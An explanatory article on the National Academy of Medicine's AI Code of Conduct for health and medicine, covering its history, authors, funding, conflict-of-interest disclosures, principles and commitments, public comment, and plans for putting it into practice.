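# The National Academy of Medicine's AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine

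## Where the code came from, who wrote it and who paid for it

The AI Code of Conduct is a voluntary set of ten principles and six commitments for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) in US health care and medical research. The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) published a draft in April 2024 and the final version in May 2025.

The NAM is a private, nongovernmental body that advises the United States on health and medicine. It began in 1970 as the Institute of Medicine, under the charter of the National Academy of Sciences, and took its present name in 2015. Its members elect new members for distinguished work in the field. The NAM does not regulate anyone, so hospitals and software companies can ignore its advice. Its influence rests on the reputation of its members and of earlier reports such as *To Err Is Human* (2000), which examined deaths from medical errors.

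The code is part of a longer NAM campaign for a "learning health system", meaning health care that continually uses data from treating patients to improve their care. The campaign goes back to a roundtable on evidence-based medicine that the institute set up in 2006. In their foreword to *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2019), by Matheny, Thadaney Israni and colleagues, Jonathan Perlin and Reed Tuckson describe a system with "best practices seamlessly embedded in the delivery process" and with new knowledge as a by-product of treating patients. It would gather data from every clinic visit into what they call a "collective memory" and use them to work out how to treat later patients better. They thought AI was the most promising tool for getting knowledge out of that memory. Their example was software that monitors patients around the clock for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction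 to infection in which a late diagnosis raises the risk of death.

### The 2019 report

The report that Perlin and Tuckson introduced, subtitled *The Hope, the Hype, the Promise, the Peril*, is the code's direct predecessor at the NAM. Michael Matheny of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Sonoo Thadaney Israni of Stanford University led its 27 authors, and Matheny later became an editor of the final code. The authors meant the report as a reference work for developers, clinicians, patients, regulators and policy makers.

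They saw promise in medical AI but had two major fears. One was that oversold products might disappoint users and cause another "AI winter", a period of sharply reduced interest and funding. The other was that AI might widen existing health disparities. An algorithm trained on biased data can treat the bias as the norm, and software used nationally spreads a bias much further than one prejudiced clinician or hospital could.

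Much of the advice in Matheny and colleagues addresses those fears. Developers should train their systems on data that represent the whole population. They should be fully open about the data and measured performance, but need not always disclose the algorithm itself. For the near term, the authors favored tools that support clinicians, and that a human can override, over tools that replace clinicians. Hospitals should use AI only where a simpler remedy would work less well, and the country should help poorly equipped providers catch up. The authors proposed more regulatory oversight where the risk to patients is higher, where the tool acts with more autonomy, and where it keeps changing after release. A companion article in the medical journal JAMA, which the American Medical Association (AMA) summarized for its members, added low trust, unsettled liability law and "inadequate evaluation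 before scaling" to the list of obstacles.

This report first appeared in 2019, although *Artificial Intelligence in Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science* (Adams, Fontaine and colleagues, 2024), the draft of the code, dates it to 2022. The NAM's prepublication copy has a 2019 copyright, and Vanderbilt's news release, which the science news site Medical Xpress ran as *AI's future potential hinges on consensus* (2019), is dated December 19, 2019. The 2022 date comes from the National Academies Press edition (Matheny, Thadaney Israni and colleagues, 2022), whose summary differs from the 2019 text only in light copy-editing. The NAM's main advice on medical AI was therefore three years old when ChatGPT was released to the public in late 2022.

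### The launch in 2023

By 2023, technology companies, health coalitions, researchers and governments had all issued their own guidance on responsible AI. Adams and colleagues observed that no one had yet harmonized these documents or compared them for overlap and completeness, and the NAM took on that work.

The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) announced the project on June 20, 2023, according to Healthcare Innovation's report that day, *National Academy of Medicine Launches AI Code of Conduct Effort* (2023). Psychiatric Times gives the same date for the NAM's news release in *National Academy of Medicine Works on AI Code of Conduct*. Work had started earlier. *New Paper Outlines Draft Code of Conduct*, the NAM's release for the 2024 draft, dates the partnership behind the code to January 2023, which also fits better with the NAM's description of a three-year project ending in December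 2025.

On the project's page, *Health Care Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct*, the NAM set itself five tasks:

- harmonize the existing sets of principles and fill the gaps between them
- get the field to adopt the result
- identify who is responsible for what at each stage of the AI lifecycle, from acquiring data to watching a tool after its introduction
- describe the "national architecture", roughly the shared infrastructure, that responsible health AI would need
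- find ways to learn faster how to govern it

The project was to cover both predictive AI, which estimates outcomes such as a patient's risk of disease, and the large language models behind chatbots. The NAM left detailed technical guidance to others, chiefly the Coalition for Health AI. In its launch announcement, *NAM Leadership Consortium Collaborates with Leading Health, Tech, Research, and Bioethics Organizations*, the NAM promised a "best practice" framework that would stay open to testing and revision.

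The final report came out about seven months before the project's planned end. A December 2023 flier from the National Academy of Medicine lists one more event, a last in-person meeting of the steering committee in the summer or fall of 2025.

### The steering committee and the authors

NAM staff picked the candidates for the steering committee. According to the National Academy of Medicine, they looked for expertise in ethics, patient advocacy, communications, health systems, technology and research. They also looked for national recognition, the ability to give strategic advice, and the "capacity to influence the adoption and embedding" of the code across the industry. That last criterion explains much of the committee's membership. A voluntary code has little effect unless large organizations adopt it, so the NAM recruited people who run them.

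The committee had three chairs: Gianrico Farrugia, chief executive of the Mayo Clinic; Roy Jakobs, chief executive of the medical technology company Philips; and Bakul Patel, who directs digital health strategy and regulatory affairs at Google and previously led digital health at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). DHInsights, a trade publication, described the effort as a coalition of "Big Tech and academia" in *NAM announces AI code of conduct project* (2023).

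NAM staff and consultants did the daily work. Laura Adams, a senior advisor at the NAM, leads the initiative and is the first-named editor of both the 2024 draft and the final report. She earlier founded and ran the Rhode Island Quality Institute, which operates the state's health records exchange, and her co-editor Elaine Fontaine was its chief operating officer. They worked under J. Michael McGinnis, the NAM's executive officer and head of its Leadership Consortium, the program that houses the project. McGinnis had also overseen the staff work on the 2019 report, and he wrote the preface to the final code with the NAM's president, Victor Dzau.

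The final report is *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025), by Adams, Fontaine and colleagues. Its 21 authors are the same people the NAM listed as its steering committee in December 2023. The committee's three chairs became the author group's "co-leads". The breakdown below groups the authors by the employer listed next to each name in the report.

| Type of employer | Number | Authors |
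|---|---|---|
| University or university medical center | 6 | Embí (Vanderbilt), Ferryman (Johns Hopkins), Gupta (Emory), Johnson (Pennsylvania), Mandl (Harvard), Payne (Washington University) |
| Technology or device company | 6 | Horvitz and Lee (Microsoft), Patel (Google), Jakobs (Philips), McGraw (Citizen Health), Saria (Bayesian Health) |
| Hospital system or insurer | 4 | Bindman (Kaiser Permanente), Decker (UnitedHealth Group), Farrugia (Mayo Clinic), Vickers (Memorial Sloan Kettering) |
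| Nonprofit institute | 3 | Mate (Institute for Healthcare Improvement), Ravitsky (The Hastings Center), Topol (Scripps Research) |
| Law firm | 1 | Daniel (Wilson Sonsini) |
| Patient advocacy | 1 | Cordovano (Enlightening Results) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Suchi Saria founded the company Bayesian Health and holds a chair at Johns Hopkins. Kedar Mate appears under a nonprofit, but the biographies in the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 report describe Mate as that nonprofit's former president and co-founder of Qualified Health, which sells generative AI to health care organizations. Moving Mate to the company row would make companies the largest group, with seven authors. No author works for a federal agency, though several once did, including Patel at the FDA, Peter Lee at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Andrew Bindman, Jodi Daniel and Deven McGraw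 at agencies of the health department.

One of the 21 authors, Grace Cordovano, works as a certified patient advocate, guiding people through cancer care. McGraw's company helps patients collect their own records, which is related work but not the same as representing patients. Andrea Downing, who co-founded a group that protects the privacy of online patient communities, is one of five people listed separately as "contributors". The NAM also thanks 22 people who served in expert working groups. They include employees of Pfizer, Philips, the data company Datavant and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but nobody from a patient organization. This is little patient representation for a code that asks developers to engage patients at every stage.

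### The funders

Adams and colleagues credit four supporters in the 2025 report: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the California Health Care Foundation, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. The NAM's project page lists the same four and Epic, which sells electronic health records, the software that hospitals and clinics use to keep patient files. Many AI tools are built into this software.

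The 2024 draft also lists Epic as a sponsor. *AI Code of Conduct for Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science*, a set of slides by Adams, Mandl and colleagues (June 2024), lists the five sponsors in the order their money arrived, with Epic fourth and the NIH last. There is no explanation of the difference with the final report's list or on the project page, and none of these lists gives amounts. No Epic employee is among the 21 authors, although Seth Hain of Epic was an author of the 2019 report.

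### Conflicts of interest and the NAM's safeguards

Employees of Microsoft, Google and Philips hold four of the 21 places and two of the three co-lead posts, and the code is meant for companies like theirs. The National Academies, which include the NAM, have faced complaints of this sort before. *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, a study of the academies' work on genetically engineered crops, describes a 1970 committee on the health effects of lead that included several employees of companies that made lead additives. In 1997 Congress passed a law that set conflict-of-interest requirements for the academies' committees and told federal agencies not to use advice from committees that fail to meet them.

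The NAM relied on disclosure to handle conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the code. Authors, editors and contributors filed statements about their business ties, financial interests, and the interests of close associates and family. In the report's front matter, Adams and colleagues describe no step at which a conflict would have kept someone out of the group.

The published disclosures are inconsistent. Eleven of the 21 authors have the entry "None". The NAM's instructions cover relationships as an "employee, owner, officer, director", and Patel and the two Microsoft authors list their employment. Jakobs, who runs Philips, has "None", as does Wyatt Decker, an executive vice president of UnitedHealth Group. Their biographies state these jobs, but readers can't tell whether "None" means that they hold no shares or that they read the form differently from their colleagues.

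Philip Payne's entry in the May 2025 report, "None", is harder to explain. In the June 2024 slides, Payne declared a board seat at the company Curimeta, a place on the advisory board of an investment firm, and a role as a "KOL" (key opinion leader, an expert whose views a company seeks out) for Roche, Abbott and Philips Healthcare. Payne may have given up those roles in between, but the biography just above the entry still mentions advisory and governance roles with health companies and venture capital firms. Adams's disclosures also changed, from "None to disclose" for all editors in the 2024 draft to a board seat at TMA Precision Health and advisory work for two other firms in the final report. The final report gives no starting dates for these roles, so both statements may have been correct when Adams made them.

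Outside review was stricter for the final report than for the earlier documents. Two of the 2019 report's editors, together with McGinnis, oversaw that report's review. The 2024 draft was a commentary in the NAM's journal, NAM Perspectives, and under the journal's current rules commentaries are read by an editorial board but not by outside reviewers. In 2025 the NAM had Paul Tang of Stanford oversee the review of the final report. The reviewers still had limited power, because the NAM neither asked them to endorse the text nor showed them the last version. The NAM also keeps their comments and the manuscript they read confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any sentence in the code resulted from a company's objection.

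The last safeguard is the document's status. The NAM published the code as a "special publication", a category for peer-reviewed work that it considers worthy of public attention without endorsing the conclusions. The views are those of the individual contributors, not a formal consensus position of the NAM or of the authors' employers. This status protects the NAM more than the reader. The NAM calls the text "the NAM AI Code of Conduct" on its website, its president co-signed the preface, and, according to a note on the review process, the authors and the NAM are jointly responsible for the content. A hospital manager who finds the code under that name will reasonably take it for the NAM's position.

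The text does not read like a document written to spare vendors. The introduction to the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 report warns that in an unregulated market "incentives for personal gain could stymie the public good", and notes that the country has no national standards for assessing health AI. The NAM's project page proposes incentives for independent evaluation and certification, with public reporting of who has been certified. Vendors would bear much of the cost of such a scheme, but the code does not require anyone to set one up.

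## How the principles and commitments were drawn up, and what they say

The 2024 draft built the code mostly from existing material. It compared 60 published documents on responsible AI, fitted the results to ten principles that the NAM already used for health care in general, and added six short rules from the steering committee's discussions. Public comment in the spring of 2024 led to small changes in wording before the final report.

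### The review of 60 documents

The editors, Adams and colleagues, began with a 2022 systematic review by Siala and Wang that named five traits of socially responsible AI in health care: human-centeredness, inclusiveness, fairness, transparency and sustainability. According to the draft, they then assessed 56 documents against these traits. The documents were research papers from 2018 to 2023, guidance from medical specialty societies for physicians who use AI, and federal policy issued up to May 2023, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework.

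Fairness and transparency were well covered in the 56 documents, but inclusiveness, sustainability and human-centeredness were not. The editors also found that Siala and Wang's framework, which was used to assess the documents, left out or barely touched on accountability, data protection, safety and the ongoing assessment of tools in use.

The editors then added four international texts, from the World Health Organization, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, because global companies build AI for use both inside and outside the United States. Across all 60 documents, they found gaps in three areas: inclusive collaboration, ongoing safety assessment, and efficiency or environmental protection.

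On collaboration, the editors thought the documents gave enough attention to biased AI but seldom connected bias with who helps build a tool. In their view, patients, clinicians, developers and regulators should all have a say, from choosing the problem to monitoring the tool once it is in use. Otherwise, a developer's unnoticed assumptions can end up in the algorithm.

The safety gap concerns what happens after approval. Some AI systems keep learning during use, so a tool that passed its tests in one place may give different results elsewhere or a year later. Even a fixed model can lose accuracy as patients, habits and technology change, which is called model drift. The editors wanted a "safety culture" in addition to regulation, and took their definition from a British advisory committee on nuclear installations.

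The third gap covers the electricity, water and minerals that AI consumes. In the draft, Adams and colleagues write that the international texts include environmental protection or efficiency, which the 56 US-focused documents lack. Two pages later they write that none of the 60 "substantively addressed the environmental implications of AI development". Both statements can be true despite the apparent contradiction, because an organization can list care for the environment among its principles without discussing how much power a data center uses or what a developer should do about it. The editors probably meant this, but they do not quote the passages.

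Readers can't check most of these judgments. The draft's reference list has 38 entries, so it can't include all 60 documents, and the editors don't give their search terms or say how many documents mention each trait. They call the review "bounded". Their categories also changed within two months. In slides from June 2024, Adams and colleagues list four gaps instead of three, adding human-centeredness, and group safety with accountability and data protection under "inconsistencies". The review is good enough to show that earlier guidance neglected some subjects, but not by how much.

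### Where the ten principles came from

The NAM already had the list of ten Code Principles, so the draft gives the review too much credit by saying that it "therefore identified" them. The National Academy of Medicine (2025) uses the same ten words, from "engaged" to "adaptive", in its general pledge for a learning health system (LHS), and the draft's editors call them the "core LHS principles".

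The list goes back to *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, a 2001 report in which the Institute of Medicine defined good care as safe, effective, patient-centered, timely, efficient and equitable. The National Academy of Medicine's *Shared Commitments for Health and Health Care*, a December 2024 commentary, describes the later addition of accessibility, transparency, accountability, adaptability and security. The list no longer includes "patient-centered" or "timely", though "engaged" overlaps considerably with "patient-centered".

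The review probably had more influence on the definitions. The National Academy of Medicine's *NAM Paper Presents Shared Commitments to Increase Performance and Trust* defines an efficient health system as one that delivers the best outcomes and affordability for the resources it has. The code's definition of "efficient" also covers the natural environment. For health care in general, "safe" means using verified protocols against unintended harm, while the code's definition includes "continuous vigilance". Both differences match gaps the editors had found.

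Adams and colleagues say that for the 2025 report they also interviewed industry experts about what the code should contain. They do not say whom they interviewed or what resulted from the interviews.

### The theory behind the six commitments

The Code Commitments are meant for quick decisions. In the draft, Adams and colleagues argue that detailed frameworks may be hard to adapt as technology changes. For instance, many existing ones require AI to be explainable and its results reproducible, both of which are difficult with large language models. In an interview for HealthITAnalytics' *Exploring the National Academy of Medicine’s AI Code of Conduct*, McGinnis similarly called the idea of an unchanging code "shortsighted and impractical".

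The authors based the form of the commitments on the theory of complex adaptive systems. Such a system has many parts that make their own decisions and react to one another. In health care, the parts include patients, clinicians, hospitals, insurers and regulators, and nobody directs them all. Feedback among the parts can turn a small local change into a large change in the whole. A computer simulation of a bird flock is a familiar example of such a system. Each bird follows a few rules about its direction and its distance from its neighbors, and the flock moves together without a leader. The authors hope for similar coordination if the people who build, buy and use health AI all follow the same six commitments.

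They offer little evidence that this works. In both the draft and the chapter of the 2025 report that presents the code, their only source for the theory is *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, the institute's own report. They give no example of a health system that changed because people in it agreed on a short list of rules.

The NAM's experience since 2001 isn't encouraging either. In its 2024 commentary, it concedes that scientific advances have not brought the gains in health or performance that people should have been able to expect, and it blames much of this on "profoundly misaligned incentives". In the introduction to the 2025 report, Adams and colleagues call progress on patient safety since *To Err Is Human* inadequate. This record suggests that shared aims achieve little while hospitals and companies earn their money in ways that conflict with them. It doesn't refute the theory, though,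 since nobody knows how American health care would have developed without those reports.

The comparison with simulated birds also fails on compliance, because every bird in the simulation obeys the rules. In the 2025 report, Adams and colleagues state the theory in terms of individuals "adhering to" agreed rules, but they do not expect the whole industry to adopt the code. They want organizations to use it as a reference when checking whether their own policies are complete. Laura Adams told a congressional briefing the same thing in October 2024. Adams's slides, in the Alliance for Health Policy's *Navigating AI in Health Care Policy* (2024), describe the commitments as "simple rules" and the goal as national alignment, "not wholesale adoption". Adams and colleagues do not say how many organizations would have to follow the rules before the system changed.

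A further difficulty is that the authors wanted rules that are "widely acceptable and broadly incontrovertible", and such rules seldom settle disputes. Suppose an AI tool saves nurses an hour a day but works slightly less well for one group of patients. The commitment to the workforce is a reason to keep it, but the commitment to equity is a reason to switch it off. The six rules are not ranked, except that human health and connection are described as the "primary aims".

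### The text of the code

These are the ten Code Principles in the final version, in shortened form.

| Code Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Engaged | Understand people's needs, preferences and goals, and give them priority throughout the AI lifecycle |
| Safe | Watch continuously for harm to individuals and groups, and have controls against it |
| Effective | Prove that the tool improves health as intended, within established ethical principles |
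| Equitable | Prove that appropriate steps were taken to make development fair and unbiased, and to share access to benefits and to protection from risk |
| Efficient | Use fewer resources to achieve better health, without harming the natural environment |
| Accessible | Give stakeholders easy access to every phase of the AI lifecycle and to its governance |
| Transparent | Publish understandable information about the AI's components, performance and outcomes |
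| Accountable | Take measurable actions, document the benefits, and have clear controls and responsibility for harm |
| Secure | Protect privacy and security with validated procedures, and treat health data as a protected resource for the common good |
| Adaptive | Keep collecting information on results and use it to improve care and research |

The six Code Commitments are shorter. The authors gave each one a new label for the final report.

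| Commitment | Label in the 2024 draft | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advance Humanity | Focus | Put human health and human connection first |
| 2. Ensure Equity | Benefits | Distribute benefits and risks fairly |
| 3. Engage Impacted Individuals | Involvement | Treat people as partners "with agency" at every stage |
| 4. Improve Workforce Well-Being | Workforce well-being | Renew the moral well-being and shared purpose of health workers |
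| 5. Monitor Performance | Monitoring | Track how AI performs and affects health and safety, and share methods and findings openly and understandably |
| 6. Innovate and Learn | Innovation | Design for wide use, adopt, learn together, keep improving and raise the standard of practice |

In the 2025 report's background chapter, Adams and colleagues define agency as people's ability to make informed choices and act on their own goals and values. This includes control over the use of their personal data in AI models and over the decisions that AI systems make or recommend. They use "human connection" mainly for the relationship between patient and clinician. They consider this relationship necessary for trust and note that physicians find much of the meaning of their work in it.

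The same chapter has a more concrete rule than any of the commitments. The authors think it may be best to design AI to support human decisions rather than replace them until there is adequate evidence that it matches or outperforms human judgment in a particular use, and can keep doing so safely and fairly. They also warn that people can rely too heavily on AI recommendations, so keeping a human in charge does not by itself make a tool safe. None of this is in the short text of commitment 1, so a hospital that copied only the six commitments into its policy would miss it.

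The authors connect the principles and the commitments in a grid they call a crosswalk. The ten principles run down the side and the six commitments across the top, and green shading marks the pairs they consider aligned. They explain the pairing of "secure" with commitment 1 as an example. A leak of health data can distress patients, which harms their mental well-being and therefore their health. It can also damage their trust, and therefore human connection. So anyone who puts health and connection first must also keep data secure.

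The example is reasonable, but by that reasoning almost any principle would align with commitment 1, since nearly every failure in health care can harm somebody's health or trust. The grid is useful for checking that no principle was lost when the authors condensed the ten principles into six commitments. It is less useful for making decisions, because each cell is either green or blank, which doesn't show how strong a link is or what to do when two principles conflict.

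### The public comment

The NAM invited comments when it published the draft on April 8, 2024. Individuals could fill in an online survey, which was to stay open until May 1, according to HealthITAnalytics' *National Academy of Medicine publishes AI Code of Conduct draft*. By June the NAM had moved the deadline to June 30. It also collected written and spoken reactions at industry events and at presentations requested by federal agencies, industry coalitions and professional associations. Adams and colleagues report that respondents included patients, family representatives, clinicians, researchers, AI developers, manufacturers and standards bodies.

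The survey asked whether the principles and commitments were clear, relevant, complete, concise, robust and adaptable. Respondents could answer "Yes", "Somewhat" or "No", and could add comments. In the 2025 report, Adams and colleagues summarize the answers as follows:

- the "vast majority" found the text relevant, clear and concise
- a smaller majority found it complete, robust and adaptable
- "only about half" thought it sufficient to focus attention and action on the issues that matter for good use of AI in health care

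The chapter with these results, the report's executive summary and Adams's slides from October 2024 all omit the percentages and the number of respondents, so "about half" could mean 10 people or 500. The authors also don't explain how they counted "Somewhat". If they added it to "Yes", the approval was weaker than it sounds. And people who fill in a survey about a draft code are unlikely to be typical of everyone who will have to work with it.

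The low score for sufficiency is the most informative result because the respondents otherwise liked the text. Adams and colleagues reply that they expected it. They had presented the draft as a "starting point for real-time decision making and detailed implementation plans", and working groups were to fill in the details in the project's second phase. This reply is fair about the plans but less convincing about the decisions. The draft's editors had also written that people who applied the simple rules would have the guidance they needed to decide responsibly in real time, which about half of the respondents apparently doubted.

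### A detailed outside comment

Four staff members of Sage Bionetworks, a nonprofit that supports open biomedical research, responded officially to the NAM and then published a point-by-point assessment online on June 19 (Novakowski, Doerr et al., 2024). They praised the principles as relevant, brief and adaptable, but thought that many, "if not most", should be more robust and complete.

Most of their questions were about who was meant or who was responsible. They asked who the "people" whose needs come first are, whether a regulator, an oversight board or a professional society decides if an application is consistent with commitment 1, and to whom information should be understandable. They also asked whether the developer, buyer or user of a tool is responsible for monitoring it, and whether sharing results "openly" means putting them in a central repository, posting them on a private website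 or providing a document on request. They wanted the accountability principle to set out a chain of funding, ownership and liability, so that nobody would have to wait for the courts to establish it. They warned that "moral well-being" would be difficult to measure.

The code's definition of "accessible" is about stakeholders' access to the AI lifecycle. Novakowski and colleagues took the word partly as a question of who may use a model, and proposed restricting access to models trained on sensitive health data because open models could endanger the privacy of individuals or whole groups. If specialists in health data read the principle this way, a hospital manager may too, which suggests a problem with borrowing words from general health care.

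The commenters also thought the revision of the Common Rule, the US regulations that protect research participants, had shown how much protection depends on completeness and continuous oversight. They recognized that it would be hard to combine completeness with the brevity the NAM had chosen.

### What changed in the final version

Adams and colleagues describe the revisions as edits "for clarity and emphasis", based on the survey, reactions to presentations, expert advice and the working groups. The draft's editors had also promised to test the text in case studies, starting with patients and their advocates, but Adams and colleagues do not mention case studies as a source.

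Seven of the ten principles are unchanged except for the spelling of "lifecycle". The authors added the word "controls" to the "safe" and "accountable" principles, so organizations should now have some means of limiting harm, rather than only watching for it or taking responsibility afterward. This is a small improvement in substance, although the authors don't specify any controls.

The wording of "Efficient" changed the most. In the draft, AI was to be "associated with reduced costs for health gained", with environmental harm falling or at least staying level. In the final version it "results in" a reduction in resources, which is a stricter standard because a tool can be associated with savings it did not cause. "Resources" is also broader than "costs" and can include staff time. The final version replaces the aim of reducing environmental harm with a condition that the gains come without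 adverse effects. No tool that runs in a data center could meet that condition literally, so readers will probably understand it as a ban on serious harm and decide for themselves what counts as serious.

Only the commitment on innovation changed in substance. The authors added "with scalable design" and shortened "standard of clinical practice" to "standard of practice", which extends it to research and administration. The innovation commitment was the only one that Novakowski and colleagues had not objected to. The other five keep the wording these critics had questioned, including "people as partners with agency", "moral well-being" and "openly and comprehensibly", and the commitments do not define these phrases. The authors did not assign responsibilities in the commitments. The working groups set out the roles of developers, health systems, patients and others in the rest of the report.

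Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, support the code but find that, even with those additions, it leaves hospitals to work out how often to check a tool and which results should trigger action. They suggest reviews after 30 and 90 days and then every quarter. They also object that the code covers nurses only under general terms such as "clinicians" and "workforce", although nurses are the largest group of health workers and often the last people to check an AI recommendation before it affects a patient. Several of these authors work at nursing schools and have an interest in the matter, but Sage Bionetworks made much the same complaint two years earlier, that the code does not name the people who are supposed to act on it.

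## How the code is meant to be put into practice

The six commitments are too general for a hospital or a software company to follow directly, and Adams and colleagues kept them general on purpose. In the 2025 report they divide the life of an AI tool into five stages, describe what each part of the health sector could do to honor the commitments, and pick the actions they consider most urgent. They expect industries and individual organizations to write their own detailed implementation guides.

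### The five stages of the AI lifecycle

The AI Code of Conduct compares several published models of software development. The simplest, from the US General Services Administration, has three stages: design, development and deployment. The model from Adams and colleagues has five.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Design | The team sets goals, identifies the people affected, and chooses clinical and economic measures of success as well as statistical ones |
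| Data management | The team collects, secures, checks and links data, and makes sure they represent the patients the tool is for |
| Development | The team builds a model, or buys one and adapts it, and keeps testing until it meets the goals, including for subgroups of patients |
| Implementation | Staff try the tool on real-world data in a test environment, then fit it into daily work and assess it again |
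| Maintenance | Staff monitor results, collect feedback, and remove a tool that fails or that nobody needs any more |

The AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine counts buying a tool as development, so a hospital that buys a finished product should test it under local conditions and may need a data scientist on its purchasing team. The code also recommends that developers plan the whole evaluation with clinicians and patients at the design stage. This makes it harder to choose a measure afterward that makes the tool look good.

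### Who is supposed to do what

The AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine counts anyone who builds health AI as a developer, from a person using a no-code tool to a device maker or a vendor of electronic health records. Many of developers' duties concern disclosure, because they know things about their products that nobody else does. The code asks them to tell buyers whose data they used, and where and when the data were collected. It also asks them to publish performance figures, warn users of likely failures, and explain what to do about them. It recognizes that this may conflict with profit and asks developers to "prioritize the Commitments while still meeting business needs", but it doesn't say what a company should do if it can't do both.

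The AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine gives researchers the role of providing independent evidence. It calls for public funding of this work because companies may be reluctant to share findings without a business reason. It also calls for researchers to automate monitoring, because hospitals will have more and more tools to monitor.

The AI Code of Conduct groups hospitals and insurers together as "health systems and payors". It says they should adapt tools to local patients, train staff, demand assessments of how a tool affects different groups, and watch for over-reliance on AI recommendations. It also suggests an "AI timeout", a point at which someone must explicitly review the AI's output. However, its discussion of patient safety follows the Lucian Leape Institute in calling manual review a weak safeguard, because clinicians won't be able to check every note and suggestion consistently.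 It says buyers should consider a tool's error rate without assuming that someone will catch the errors. A careful hospital would therefore use timeouts only as an extra precaution.

A joint list of duties for hospitals and insurers hides a conflict between them and is of little help in resolving it. In a passage on paying for AI, Adams and colleagues describe how hospitals use it to maximize what they bill, while insurers use it to deny more claims faster. Each side responds to the other's tools.

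Patients and their advocates have the most specific list:

- performance labels as readable as the nutrition labels on food
- AI recommendations about a patient's care in that patient's record, with a right to see them
- a public directory of the decision-support tools each health system uses
- a right to opt out, especially if AI raises costs without much effect on outcomes
- representatives with real authority and a legally enforceable duty of loyalty to patients

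But these are things patients could "advocate" or "call for". The list for hospitals includes neither the directory nor the right to opt out, so nobody is responsible for providing them.

Federal agencies can compel others to act, but the NAM cannot instruct the government, so Adams and colleagues mostly suggest what these agencies could do. The NIH could run a public register of AI performance, similar to its register of clinical trials. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public insurance programs, could forbid health plans from using AI to deny coverage in ways that harm patients, and could favor products that comply with the commitments when setting payments. The FDA could add the principles and commitments to its criteria for approving products.

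### An example: software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR was the first autonomous medical AI device that the FDA approved. It detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in images of the eye. It makes the diagnosis itself instead of advising a clinician, so a primary care practice can use it without an eye specialist. Adams and colleagues cite promising evidence that such tools lead more people to have eye exams.

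The AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine uses the device in a short discussion of conflicting principles but doesn't follow it through the lifecycle. The code's stages and lists of duties imply roughly the following division of work when a clinic buys such a tool.

| Stage | Who does what | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The clinic asks patients and staff why people miss eye exams, and sets targets for screening and follow-up. The developer assesses likely benefits and harms. | 1, 3 |
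| Data management | The developer documents the source of the training images and looks for missing groups. Patient representatives help decide how to use patients' data. | 2, 3 |
| Development | The clinic compares the tool's results with specialists' diagnoses for its own patients, group by group. The FDA reviews the product. | 2, 5 |
| Implementation | The clinic runs a trial, trains staff, tells patients that software makes the diagnosis, and decides who follows up a positive result. | 1, 3, 4 |
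| Maintenance | The clinic tracks missed cases and false alarms and reports them. The developer investigates and tells users about changes. Researchers study whether patients' health improves. | 5, 6 |

This is a sensible plan, but the clinic would still have to decide how many missed cases are too many and who pays for a wrong diagnosis. The paper warns that health workers may be personally liable for errors made with AI. It suggests that buyers use contracts to make developers liable for faulty output, while the clinic or its staff remain liable for misuse. A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

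### When the principles conflict

The AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine treats its ten principles as goals and its six commitments as a procedure for weighing the principles when they conflict. It lists four possible conflicts: safety or effectiveness against transparency, adaptability against accountability, equity against security, and engagement against efficiency.

They use IDx-DR as an example of conflict between adaptability and accountability. They argue that software that learns from data is adaptive, and that changes in its performance can make errors hard to explain. This defines "adaptive" too broadly, because a developer can train a model on data and then freeze it before release. They do not say whether IDx-DR changes while in use.

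Their solution is also incomplete. They write that accountability and adaptability both advance human health, so people must rank one commitment above another in context, with everyone concerned taking part. They favor accountability on grounds of equity, because it leads people to ask whether errors fall mostly on certain groups. They think adaptability may matter more in some life-threatening situations, with rules agreed in advance for changing the software. Their judgments are reasonable but come from their own knowledge of medicine and ethics. The commitments were supposed to settle conflicts between principles, but they also have to be ranked.

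Adams and colleagues have better evidence on equity and security. Using health data only from people who have opted in seems to protect patients best, but it can make the data less representative. They cite a 2023 meta-analysis by de Man and colleagues in which consent averaged 84% under opt-in rules and 96.8% under opt-out. Where both procedures were explained, the rates were 21% and 95.6%. The people who opted in were also more likely to be male, educated and well paid, so an AI system trained on their data might work less well for everyone else. This is a strong argument for opt-out consent, at least for some uses. Adams and colleagues do not recommend it, but write that the commitment to equity "prompts reflection" and that monitoring can reduce the risk.

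The conflict between engagement and efficiency is the only one of the four that directly involves cost, and the only one without a worked scenario. Suppose a small rural clinic can afford the eye-screening software but not the staff to test and monitor it. The commitment to equity is a reason to buy the software, since the clinic's patients may live far from a specialist, but the commitment to monitoring is a reason not to. Adams and colleagues write that poorly resourced providers may either go without AI or fail to control it properly, and that either could widen disparities. They propose outside help, but until it arrives the clinic has to choose, and the code doesn't specify which risk is worse.

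### Tight-Loose-Tight

The AI Code of Conduct uses a management model from Caldwell and colleagues (2005), called Tight-Loose-Tight, to spread its practices across a whole industry. National leaders first agree on goals, principles, laws and standards. Local organizations then choose how to apply them. Finally, everyone measures the results the same way, and the findings feed back into the shared goals.

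The middle phase allows freedom because local conditions differ. A rural hospital that treats many migrant farmworkers may need to adapt a tool to their languages and find ways to follow up with them. This phase also includes experiments with regulation and payment. In a "regulatory sandbox", for instance, officials exempt a product from a rule and compare the results with those under the existing rule. Adams and colleagues cite estimates that a chatbot might cost several thousand dollars a year, while building a complex predictive model into existing systems could cost hundreds of thousands over time. Many published estimates leave out monitoring, training and maintenance.

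The model depends on the final measurements, which hardly existed in 2025. The AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine states that health AI has no standard metrics and no body responsible for codifying how to evaluate it. It says that one metric is unlikely to suit every tool, but suggests that people could standardize how they choose metrics, monitor tools and retire them. Without the final measurements, the code offers hospitals shared aims and local freedom, which they largely had already.

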